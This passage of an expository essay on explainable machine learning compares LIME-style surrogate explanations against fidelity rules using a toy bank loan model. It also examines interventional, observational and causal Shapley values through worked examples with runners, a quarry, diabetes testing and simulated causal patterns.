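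Fleisher grants that an outright mistake can also make a model simpler, so doing the three jobs is only evidence that a falsehood is a good idealization. He also grants that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present, but he claims that nothing in principle rules them out. Sullivan argues that he shows that methods such as LIME aim at minimalist idealization, which distorts only what makes no difference, but not that they achieve it. To find that out, somebody has to test particular explanations of a particular model.

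### Three rules for testing e

Sullivan proposes three rules that such a test could use. The map rule requires e to give the same output as b for every input:

∀x b(x) = e(x)

The elimination rule looks at one decision at a time. Let X be all the features of an application and I_e the set of features that e treats as irrelevant. Removing any selection Y of those features must leave b's decision as it was:

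∀Y ⊂ I_e b(X − Y) = b(X)

The prob rule relaxes either of these, and asks only that it hold with a probability above some threshold t:

∀x P(rule(x)) > t

The bank's model b is small enough to check by hand. Let e be the explanation "refused because of high debt". It predicts a refusal when debt is high and an approval otherwise, and treats income and postcode as irrelevant. Few models can run with an input missing, so "removing" income or postcode means switching it to its other value.

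| Debt | Income | Postcode | b | e | Same output? | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | P | refuse | refuse | yes | passes |
| high | low | other | refuse | refuse | yes | passes |
| high | good | P | refuse | refuse | yes | passes |
| high | good | other | refuse | refuse | yes | passes |
| low | low | P | refuse | approve | no | fails |
| low | low | other | approve | approve | yes | fails |
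| low | good | P | approve | approve | yes | fails |
| low | good | other | approve | approve | yes | fails |

e agrees with b on seven of the eight inputs, or 87.5%. The map rule fails, since it allows no exceptions, but prob(map) passes at a threshold of 0.8. This percentage counts all eight kinds of applicant equally, which a real bank's customers wouldn't do. If 30% of them had low debt, low income and postcode P, agreement would drop to 70% and prob(map) would fail, with the same b and the same e. The errors aren't spread evenly either. Every person of that one kind gets a wrong explanation, and nobody else does.

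For applicants with high debt, elimination passes because no change to income or postcode alters the refusal. Since e leaves out only what made no difference to their refusals, it is a successful minimalist idealization, even though it is false as a general account of b. For the applicant with low debt, low income and postcode P, e fails under either rule. It predicts approval, but the applicant was refused, and changing either the income or the postcode alone would have reversed the refusal.

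In the last three rows, e predicts the right output but fails elimination. An applicant with low debt, low income and another postcode gets the loan, but would lose it by moving to P. One with low debt, a good income and another postcode would lose it if their income fell and they moved to P. For these applicants, e wrongly treats income and postcode as irrelevant. So e matches b for seven kinds of applicant but passes elimination for only four. Sullivan suspects that an explanation may have to satisfy both rules, and this small case supports that suspicion.

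Elimination also has gaps. An e that lists every feature passes automatically because it leaves nothing out, so the rule is useful only if e must also be brief. Two rival explanations can also both pass. For the applicant with high debt, low income and postcode P, "because of high debt" passes, and so does "because of low income and the postcode", since b would refuse on either ground.

Which rule to use depends on what the explanation is for. Sullivan thinks prob can be enough for engineers looking for bugs or bias in b, because they care about what usually happens. An applicant wants the actual reason for one decision, which may not be the most probable one.

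### Stand-ins as toy models

The rule "Refuse if debt is high" can also summarize b as a whole. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, calls such very simple summaries toy surrogate models and considers them more useful to ordinary people than local methods such as LIME. He argues that someone who only tries out changes to one application learns piecemeal correlations and lacks the general picture of b needed to work out other cases.

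Páez agrees with Fleisher that false models can give understanding, but he doesn't think toy surrogates are idealizations of either familiar kind. In Galilean idealization, scientists distort a theory only because they can't yet do the full calculation, and they plan to put the detail back. Nobody plans to put the detail back into a surrogate, because the result would be b, the model it stands in for. Minimalist idealization doesn't fit either, in his view, because it requires one correct set of difference-makers, and there are usually many equally accurate surrogates that use different features.

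This happens easily in the bank example. "Refuse if debt is high or income is low" also agrees with b on seven of eight inputs, and so does "refuse if debt is high or the postcode is P". Fidelity therefore gives no reason to prefer any of these rules to the one that mentions only debt. The elimination test favours the two longer rules, since each passes it for six kinds of applicant and the debt rule passes for only four, but it doesn't separate the longer rules from each other. Páez is right, then, that accuracy doesn't single out one surrogate. There can still be a fact about what makes a difference to b, because anybody with access to b can change an input and see whether the decision changes.

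Páez values a toy surrogate for what people can do with it. It has to approximate the black-box model b reasonably well, and researchers have to test it on its intended users. One of his examples meets both conditions. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a black-box model that predicted the risk of type II diabetes, and people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Such tests are not routine. In a 2021 survey that Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

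His other two examples fit less well. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, and on a dataset of 165,000 cases it did as well as a black-box model with 64 features. But its makers fitted it to what defendants did, not to the outputs of a black box. The same goes for his other example, decision lists for predicting strokes. Both are simple models of w that could replace b, as Rudin recommends. Their accuracy doesn't show that any e describes a b correctly.

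### How well stand-ins match in practice

Researchers measure fidelity in different ways, so the published figures can't be compared directly. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the researchers could see which features, at most ten, each prediction used. LIME found over 90% of those features. This is close to what elimination requires, although the classifiers were not black boxes.

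Later tests mostly measured how often e and b gave the same label, as the map rule does. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, compared methods on bail decisions, school graduation and depression. Sullivan reports that the best method approached 85% agreement and that LIME often scored lower. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), LIME agreed with a neural network on 82% to 90% of cases across three datasets. All of these would pass prob(map) at 0.8, like the e in the example. Sullivan doubts that 0.8 is high enough if the aim is to identify what caused a decision.

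The gap remains for linear explanations in more recent work. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested explanations of positive decisions by checking whether other people who fitted the explanation also got a positive decision from b. LIME's false positive rate was 19.8% on credit data from the company FICO, 15.7% on a German credit dataset and 3.3% on a third set of loans. The other methods in the comparison had no false positives.

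Much of the error seems to come from the straight line. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports significantly smaller errors for a non-linear version of LIME. *SymTorch* (2026) uses a more flexible formula for e and compares it with LIME on eight datasets, at five points in each. The formula matched b much more closely. We would expect this if LIME loses curvature and interactions, but a formula that captures them is harder for an applicant to read.

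*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity on artificial copies of the case, as is common for local methods. A high score therefore means that e matches b on computer-generated applications, and it may match less well on the bank's real customers. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that two runs of LIME on the same case can give different explanations because LIME draws its copies at random.

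### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had run into this in their daily work. The researchers also compared six methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median correlation between the methods' rankings of features was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

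That later paper also argues that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods compute different quantities. It recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output of b and divide the input into the same features. LIME's numbers can be changes per standard deviation of a feature, while those from SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, can be changes in probability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore compares the two only by rank or after rescaling. It also compares each method with itself under different random seeds, because without knowing how much a method's explanations vary by chance, it is hard to tell a real conflict from noise.

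Pratama and Tseng compared LIME and SHAP on a credit model they had built from 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.43, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The ranking matters to an applicant who will hear only the top one or two reasons, because it determines which reasons those are.

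Pratama and Tseng also report that income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the other half. They count this as instability, but it may not be. A low income should raise the risk and a high income should lower it, so a sensible model would produce an even split.

### Using several partial models

If no single e satisfies the rules, Sullivan suggests giving up on minimalist idealization and using several explanations side by side, which philosophers call multiple-model idealization. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations would each capture part of how b works, and each could meet a less demanding standard than an explanation that has to stand alone. Features that turn up under several methods are more likely to matter. People can also manipulate explanations of this kind, but Sullivan expects a varied set to be harder to manipulate than a single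 one.

The bank can combine two explanations, "refused because of high debt" and "refused because of low income and postcode P". Alone, the debt rule agrees with b on seven of the eight inputs, and the income-and-postcode rule on only five. If the bank takes either rule as enough for a refusal, the two together match b on all eight.

But somebody has to choose that reading. If the bank reads the rules as requiring both to apply, agreement falls to four inputs out of eight, which is worse than either rule on its own. Averaging doesn't settle the matter, because for four kinds of applicant one rule predicts a refusal and the other an approval. The average is then exactly one half, while b refuses all four. Sullivan says the main unsolved problem with her proposal is that it has no rule for combining conflicting models, and she calls solving it a considerable undertaking.

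Pratama and Tseng rescaled and averaged LIME and SHAP scores on real data, then passed the four features with the highest averages to a small language model, which wrote two or three sentences for each applicant. In one case they checked, the text described three of the four features as raising the risk when their scores indicated that they lowered it. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but a readable summary of several explanations is itself another model, and it can misrepresent the scores it is based on.

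The other drawback is that several explanations at once can confuse and overload people. Sullivan cites evidence of this and concedes that the approach may only be useful to engineers who audit models. An auditor who receives both of the bank's rules can query b and find that either one is enough for a refusal. An applicant with high debt, low income and postcode P can't do that, and may reasonably suppose that paying off the debt would get them the loan.

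## Two correlated features and the choice of Shapley value

SHAP, whose scores Pratama and Tseng averaged with LIME's, gets its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a team should divide its joint earnings when some members contribute more than others. He let the players join one at a time, noted how much the earnings rose as each one arrived, and averaged this over every order in which they could have joined. Player i then gets

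φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n players. S is the group that joined before i, and v(S) is what that group would earn alone. Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on this formula in 2017. The features of an input are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between b's output for that input and b's average output. v(S) should be b's output when we know only the features in S. As with the loan model's missing salary, somebody has to decide what to put in place of the other features. Shapley's proof doesn't help with that decision, because it assumes that v is given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found that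 researchers had made this choice in several ways and so had several different "Shapley values" for the same prediction.

### Two rules for absent features

The interventional rule fills in the absent features with values from other cases in the data, whatever the known features are. Write x_S for the known values and X_T for the absent features. Then

v(S) = E[b(x_S, X_T)]

where E is the average over many such draws. The observational rule uses only cases that match the known features:

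v(S) = E[b(X) | X_S = x_S]

If we know an applicant's salary but not their credit limit, the interventional rule takes credit limits from all applicants, and the observational rule takes them from applicants with the same salary. Many papers call these the marginal and conditional rules.

The smallest example in which the Shapley values differ has two features, and the model b(x) = x₁ uses only the first. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.8, and we want to explain the output for the input (1, 1). The model outputs 1 for this input and 0 on average, so the Shapley values divide a difference of 1 between the two features.

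| Known features | v, interventional | v, observational |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when we know X₂ alone. The interventional rule then draws X₁ from the whole population, where X₁ averages 0. The observational rule draws X₁ only from cases with X₂ = 1, where X₁ averages 0.8 because the features are correlated.

Two features can join in two orders. If X₁ comes first, it raises v from nothing known to X₁ known, and if it comes second, it raises v from X₂ known to both known. Averaging the two gives, under the interventional rule,

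φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1

φ₂ = ½ [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

and under the observational rule,

φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6

φ₂ = ½ [(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4

Both pairs add up to 1, as they must. But the observational rule gives 40% of the credit to a feature that b doesn't use. If the question is which inputs make a difference to b's output, the right values are 1 and 0, since the output stays at 1 however much we change X₂. Sullivan's elimination rule wouldn't catch the mistake, because the observational values leave neither feature out.

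### Three worlds that produce the same data

Now suppose X₁ is a runner's fitness, X₂ is how much they train, and the outcome in w is a race score that equals X₁ and that b predicts perfectly. A coach wants to know what would happen to the score if a runner trained one unit more.

That depends on why fitness and training go together, and at least three structural causal models fit the data. Training may produce fitness:

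X₂ := U

X₁ := 0.8 × X₂ + V

Fit people may enjoy training and do more of it:

X₁ := U

X₂ := 0.8 × X₁ + V

Or a common cause Z, such as good general health, may produce both:

X₁ := √0.8 × Z + V₁

X₂ := √0.8 × Z + V₂

U and Z are standard normal, V has variance 0.36, V₁ and V₂ have variance 0.2, and all are independent. In all three worlds, both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, so no amount of observational data on runners could distinguish these worlds. But if the coach adds one unit of training, the race score rises by 0.8 in the world where training produces fitness and does not change in the other two.

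The Shapley values are the same in all three worlds because we calculate them from b and the data. The interventional value of 0 for training would mislead the coach in the world where training works. The observational value of 0.4 is half the true effect in that world and is also wrong in the other two. It does reflect the information that training carries about fitness in the data, but that information is present whether or not training produces fitness.

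The word "interventional" makes this easy to miss. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who gave the rule its causal justification in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguished the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. They meant interventions on those numbers and said explicitly that they were not discussing causes outside the computer. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) restate this as a condition in *FADO*: interventional Shapley values describe interventions in the world only if no feature influences another and no two features share a cause. Training and fitness violate this condition in all three worlds.

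### A loan and a leukemia dataset

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice of rule depends on what people want to understand. They recommended the interventional rule for understanding a particular model and the observational rule for understanding the data it was trained on, and supported each recommendation with an experiment.

For the first, they used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule. Then they replaced up to ten of the top features, one after another, with the average applicant's values and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

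It could hardly have done otherwise. For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly this amount. The interventional ranking therefore puts the most effective replacements first by construction. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result. The experiment shows which entries in an application b responds to, and tells us nothing about whether a borrower who changed them in real life would be more likely to repay.

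The biology experiment used gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Researchers in this field want to know which genes determine how a cancer responds to a drug. To have a known answer, Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 and some random noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values under each rule. They identified more of the 40 genes with either rule than they would have with a random ordering, and more with the observational rule than with the interventional one.

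The difference arises because Lasso tends to keep one gene and drop the rest when several rise and fall together, and it may drop a true cause. The interventional rule gives a dropped gene no credit, while the observational rule gives it part of the credit, as it did with X₂. This brings back some of the true causes. The observational rule also credits genes that are not causes, which outnumber the causes here by 24 to one, but the ranking still improved overall.

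I think "true to the data" is a fair name for this, but the simulation's design made it unusually safe to infer causes from the data. The simulated response depended on the genes and on noise, and no gene depended on the response, so a gene could correlate with the response only by being one of the 40 or by correlating with one of them. In real patients, the disease can also change a gene's activity, and the observational rule would credit that gene too. Chen and colleagues wanted a list of genes for further testing, which is a more modest aim than identifying causes.

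They also found a faster way to spread the credit. Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, did about as well with the interventional rule as Lasso did with the observational one. Fitting it took seconds, whereas the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. The spreading now happens in b rather than e, so e can reflect b's actual coefficients and still identify most of the features in a correlated group.

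### Why an unused feature should get nothing

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined v by the observational rule. Because that was hard to compute, their software used the interventional rule as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued against these efforts because they thought the interventional rule already gave the right quantity.

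Their main argument is an example much like the one above, with b(x) = x₁ and two binary features that always have the same value. The observational rule gives X₂ a Shapley value of ¼ when both features are 1. Janzing and colleagues note that this is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, even though b ignores X₂, because the condition applies to v, not to b. Under the observational rule, learning X₂ changes v because it tells us what X₁ is. But they think that people who ask for an explanation care about b.

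They also tested both rules on linear models, with simulated data and with smartphone recordings of human movement. For the recordings, they picked four of 561 features at random, trained a model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured error as distance from βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the interventional value of a linear model. The interventional values had smaller errors, which confirms that the software works and that the two rules differ in practice, but doesn't show that the formula is the right target.

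The observational rule can also be useful because it credits features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The interventional rule gave body mass index no credit, while the observational rule gave it some because it correlates with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the observational rule could therefore reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its builders had removed.

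### Inputs that could not occur

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, develop that suggestion. They trained a neural network on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output caused by switching the entry for sex. The modified network agreed with the original on 98.5% of cases and was just as accurate. Its interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values were about the same for both networks.

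A zero is correct about the second network in the sense that switching the entry no longer changes the output. But a regulator who saw only the zero might conclude that the network had stopped treating men and women differently, when nearly all of its predictions were unchanged. The observational value has the opposite weakness, because it would be above zero for any model that uses features correlated with sex, whether the model reconstructs a person's sex from them or uses them for some other reason. In the example above, training gets a value of 0.4 for b = x₁, even though training does not appear in b.

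Their more general objection is that the interventional rule evaluates b on inputs that don't exist. It combines one person's features with another's, and b's output for the mixture may be meaningless because b was never trained on such cases. The set of inputs that can really occur is called the data manifold, and two models can agree everywhere on it yet differ greatly elsewhere. If training and fitness were perfectly correlated, b = x₁ and b = x₂ would make the same prediction for every runner, but the interventional rule would give all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. The observational rule would split the credit evenly in both.

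An experiment by Frye and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were centered on the opposite value. A model learned to spot these outliers with perfect accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as correct only if it gave the five largest Shapley values to those five features. The interventional explanations failed a quarter of the time with the least noise and two-thirds of the time with the most, and the observational ones failed far less often. The interventional calculation splices cases together, and splicing two ordinary cases often produces something that looks like an outlier.

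The standard favors one side here too, because Frye and colleagues took the correct answer from the process that generated the data, and a model can detect outliers perfectly without weighting the five features equally. Still, the spliced outliers are a problem for anyone who wants to know how b handles the cases it will be given.

They also proved that, under the observational rule, v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given the features in S as b's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The gain in accuracy from adding a feature, averaged over the subsets using Shapley's weights, matched the observational values. So for a very good model, these values measure how well each feature predicts the outcome, which is as much as the data alone can support.

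### The argument since then

Researchers disagree about which rule is standard. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the observational rule has become standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for models built from decision trees, use the interventional rule by default. A reader who sees only "SHAP value" in a report can't tell which rule was used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says authors should specify the rule, because in general the two agree only when the features are independent.

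Some researchers still object to impossible inputs. Jullum and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, argue that b's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the observational rule, arguing that the alternative puts too much weight on a model's algebraic form. But the observational rule requires the distribution of the absent features given every set of known ones. With 20 features there are about a million such sets, and analysts must estimate these distributions from limited data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) treats the resulting errors as the drawback of the observational rule, just as impossible inputs are the drawback of the alternative.

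*RelShap* (2026) proposes a compromise that lets the analyst keep either rule but excludes combinations that break a known constraint, such as an age of 35 with the life stage "older". This removes the worst inputs without estimating any conditional distribution. It would change nothing for the runners, since a very fit person who never trains is unlikely but possible.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but several made the reviewers more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating rose by 58% with the observational rule and by 11% with the interventional one, though the 11% could be chance. Analysts may find a case more convincing when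 they see credit spread over many plausible features, but the study didn't test this.

### Putting causes into the formula

If neither rule answers the coach's question, we can try a v that does. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define it as b's average output after an intervention in the world:

v(S) = E[b(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The notation do(…) marks the intervention, which also changes everything downstream. For the runners, only the entry for known training changes. It is 0.8 where training produces fitness and 0 in the other two worlds. The Shapley values for fitness and training are then 0.6 and 0.4 in the first world and 1 and 0 in the other two, so they now differ between the first world and the others.

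The coach should still be careful with the 0.4. One more unit of training raises the score by 0.8, but the formula halves this because it averages over both orders, and training adds nothing when fitness is fixed first. Heskes and colleagues also describe an asymmetric version that only allows orders in which causes come before effects, which gives training 0.8 and fitness 0.2. They think the choice of version may depend on context. When events follow one another in time, people tend to credit the root cause, as the asymmetric version does.

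In this example b's output and the race score are the same number, but a model's output usually differs from the outcome. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) distinguishes between using Shapley values to explain a model's output and using them to explain the outcome itself. The two explanations can differ, as they did when somebody pushed the barometer's needle. *CAS* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a prediction's difference from a reference prediction, which SHAP divides among the features, and the difference an action would make to the outcome. It notes that an action can have a real effect even when its feature gets little credit for the prediction, as with the coach under the interventional rule.

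Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that the data alone can even suggest an effect in an absurd direction. A doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their made-up model, glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is noise. Consider a reading of 125. After 100 grams of carbohydrate, this is what we would expect from a healthy person. After none, it is what we would expect from somebody with diabetes. So for a given reading, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and the observational Shapley values for carbohydrate come out negative. Somebody who took them for causes would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

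Martin and Haufe propose treating the other features as if somebody had set them, while still observing the feature under study. A glucose level set from outside carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the value for carbohydrate drops to zero, which removes one misleading association. But the values still don't measure effects. Glucose keeps a positive value because a high reading is still a sign of diabetes. In the equation diabetes raises glucose and not the reverse, so lowering the reading wouldn't cure the disease.

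All of these methods need causal knowledge from somewhere. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses a structural causal model, aiming for statements such as that a high family income raised the chance of admission by 10%. Flaxman and colleagues try to do without such a model. They train a network on simulated tables with known causes, and it then estimates from a new table how much changing each feature would change the outcome. This can work when the data contain some trace of the causal direction. For example, in linear systems without hidden common causes, noise that isn't normally distributed leaves such a trace.

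The runners' data contain none, because everything in them is linear and normal. Flaxman and colleagues show that in such cases even the best possible version of their method returns an average over the causal models that fit, weighted by how common each was in the method's training data. If our three worlds were equally common there, the method would estimate that a unit of training adds about 0.27 to the race score, which isn't true in any of them. The coach would do better to assign extra training to some runners at random and compare their scores with the others'. A difference of 0.8 per unit would single out the world in which training produces fitness, but a difference of zero would leave the other two possible.

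## Simulated data in which the true causes are known

The coach can settle the matter because coaches decide who trains more. Researchers testing whether an explanation method identifies causes can instead write a structural causal model, generate data from it, train b on the data and explain b. Since they wrote the equations, they can calculate the effect of any intervention and compare it with the explanation.

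### A useful feature with no link to the outcome

Suppose a quarry wants to estimate how much stone each truck carries. A scale weighs the loaded truck, and the truck's papers give its empty weight. Write z for the load and d for the empty truck, both in tons above or below the average. The outcome and the two features are

y = z

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The load y and the truck's weight x₂ vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The best model is b = x₁ − x₂, which subtracts the truck's weight from the scale reading and gives the load exactly. The best model that uses only the scale reading is 0.5 × x₁, with an average squared error of 0.5. Guessing the average load every time gives an error of 1. Adding x₂ therefore removes half of the original error, although x₂ has zero correlation with y because heavy trucks carry no more stone on average than light ones.

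Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable, because b uses it to remove the part of x₁ unrelated to the outcome. The breakfast in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example is another.

"The truck's empty weight matters" is a true answer to the model-model question, because b's estimate drops by a ton if a clerk enters an empty weight that is one ton too high. It is a misleading answer to the model-world question, because it suggests that the choice of truck affects the load. If the quarry puts the same load on a truck that really is one ton heavier, x₁ and x₂ both rise by one, and even b's estimate stays the same.

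Choosing the other rule for Shapley values doesn't solve this. For a truck with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, b outputs 2. The interventional rule gives 3 to the scale reading and −1 to the empty weight. Under the observational rule, the empty weight adds nothing if we learn it first. If we learn it second, it raises the expected load from 1.5 to 2, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Both rules give the empty weight a nonzero value, with opposite signs, even though it is unrelated to the load.

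Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a version of this example and a noisier one. In the noisier one, the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the outcome plus noise, and the second is only noise, but the two noises are correlated. If c is their correlation and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, the weights of the best linear model have the ratio

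w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂

With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times as large as s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that, because of cases like this, people can't get rid of suppressors by keeping only the top-ranked features.

Haufe and colleagues list popular methods that mathematical analysis has shown to credit suppressors, including LIME, SHAP under both rules, counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients, and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and records how much worse b becomes. For linear models, several methods that trace the output back through b return b's weights, so they credit a suppressor whenever b uses one. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested methods on simulated linear data instead,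 and many popular ones also did poorly.

Replacing the black box with a simple model, as Rudin recommends, would not help here, because the quarry's b is already a single subtraction and people can still misread it. The usual tests of fidelity would not detect the misreading either. Many of them remove a feature that e marks as important and check whether b gets worse. If we replace every truck's empty weight with the average, b's squared error rises from 0 to 1, the same as guessing the average load. An explanation that highlights x₂ therefore passes, as it should if the test is about b.

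Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature has a statistical association with the outcome. They consider this necessary, though not sufficient, for most of what people want from explanations, including checks on b itself. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure differs with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is unusual. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might mistakenly reject this model because it uses age. Similarly, a regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex can't tell from the weight whether the model uses sex as a predictor in its own right or to correct other features for differences between men and women.

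These are real risks, but the proposed condition concerns w. An explanation of the quarry's b that met this condition would have to omit a feature that b needs. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know everything b uses, and that no single explanation will suit developers, doctors and regulators. This is close to Sullivan's conclusion, although Haufe and colleagues start from statistics.

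Some methods do meet the condition in these examples. One is the Pattern approach, which relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the quarry example, the output of b equals the load, which does not vary with the empty weight, so x₂ gets zero. But the approach would still credit a barometer for the rain, because the barometer's reading is correlated with rain.

### Five causal patterns

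Flaxman and colleagues compared SHAP with true causal effects in five simulated patterns. They measured the effect of a feature X on the outcome Y as

τ = (E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / σ

where X is in standard deviations from its average and σ is the standard deviation of Y. A τ of 1 means that moving the feature from one standard deviation below average to one above raises the outcome by one standard deviation. For each pattern they generated 50 versions with random strengths, trained a model made of decision trees, and averaged the results. The last column is for FADO, their own method.

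| Pattern | Feature | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause: X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Confounded feature: Z → X, Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mediated cause: X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Mediated cause: X → M → Y | M | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Effect of the outcome: Y → X | X | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Collider: W → X, Y → X | X | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP's scale differs from that of the true effects, so its values are best compared with one another.

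A direct cause is the easy case. If fitness raises race scores, then b relies on fitness, SHAP attributes part of the prediction to it, and making a runner fitter improves the score.

The confounded feature is like the barometer, except that b now has the air pressure as an input too. Pushing the needle doesn't change the rain, and SHAP attributes almost none of b's prediction to the needle because b relies on the pressure instead. The two agree only because the common cause is in the data. If b had only the barometer reading, as in the original example, SHAP would attribute the whole prediction to the needle.

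Training (X) improves fitness (M), which in turn improves the score, so training is a mediated cause. Here SHAP errs in the other direction, assigning X only 0.08 when changing it has an effect of 1.08, because X gives b almost no information beyond what M provides. A coach who used SHAP values to decide what to work on would therefore skip the training.

A model could accurately predict a runner's score from the prize money they won, which is an effect of the score. SHAP would attribute the prediction to the money, but paying the runner more afterwards would not change the score.

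A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and in this pattern one of them is the outcome. The quarry's scale reading is a collider because both the load and the truck contribute to it. Leaning on the scale raises the reading without adding any stone. The true effect in this pattern is zero, but linear regression estimates it at 1.64, which is even further off than the 1.11 from a plain correlation. The regression uses W as a suppressor, which makes X a better predictor, so X gets more weight.

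SHAP assigns 0.52 to the direct cause, 0.52 to the effect of the outcome and 0.53 to the collider, so no cut-off could separate the direct cause from the other two. All three values may still be accurate for the model b, which relies on each of these features to make its predictions.

### How FADO is trained and where it fails

FADO estimates effects directly from a table of data, so it addresses w without using a model that predicts the outcome. It does not explain b.

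To train their network, which has 14.2 million parameters, Flaxman and colleagues drew random structural causal models from eleven families, including linear equations, polynomials, small neural networks and systems with a hidden common cause. They generated a table from each model and calculated the true τ of every feature. The network received the table without the equations and learned to reduce the squared error of its estimates. Training took 150,000 steps with eight tables each, or 1.2 million tables in total, and lasted about 15 hours on one processor.

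They tested it on 500 new worlds in each of several settings and correlated the estimated effects with the true ones. In linear worlds with five features and noise that wasn't normally distributed, FADO reached 0.98 and SHAP 0.51. LiNGAM, an older method that assumes this kind of world, reached 1.00. When small neural networks generated the data, LiNGAM fell to 0.31 while FADO stayed at 0.98.

With a hidden common cause, FADO's correlation fell to 0.83. In a separate test, its average error on features with no effect was 0.17 with hidden confounding and 0.02 in ordinary linear worlds. Causal knowledge from outside the data helps a lot under hidden confounding. A Shapley method given the true causal model reached 0.94, compared with 0.80 for FADO, which did not have the model.

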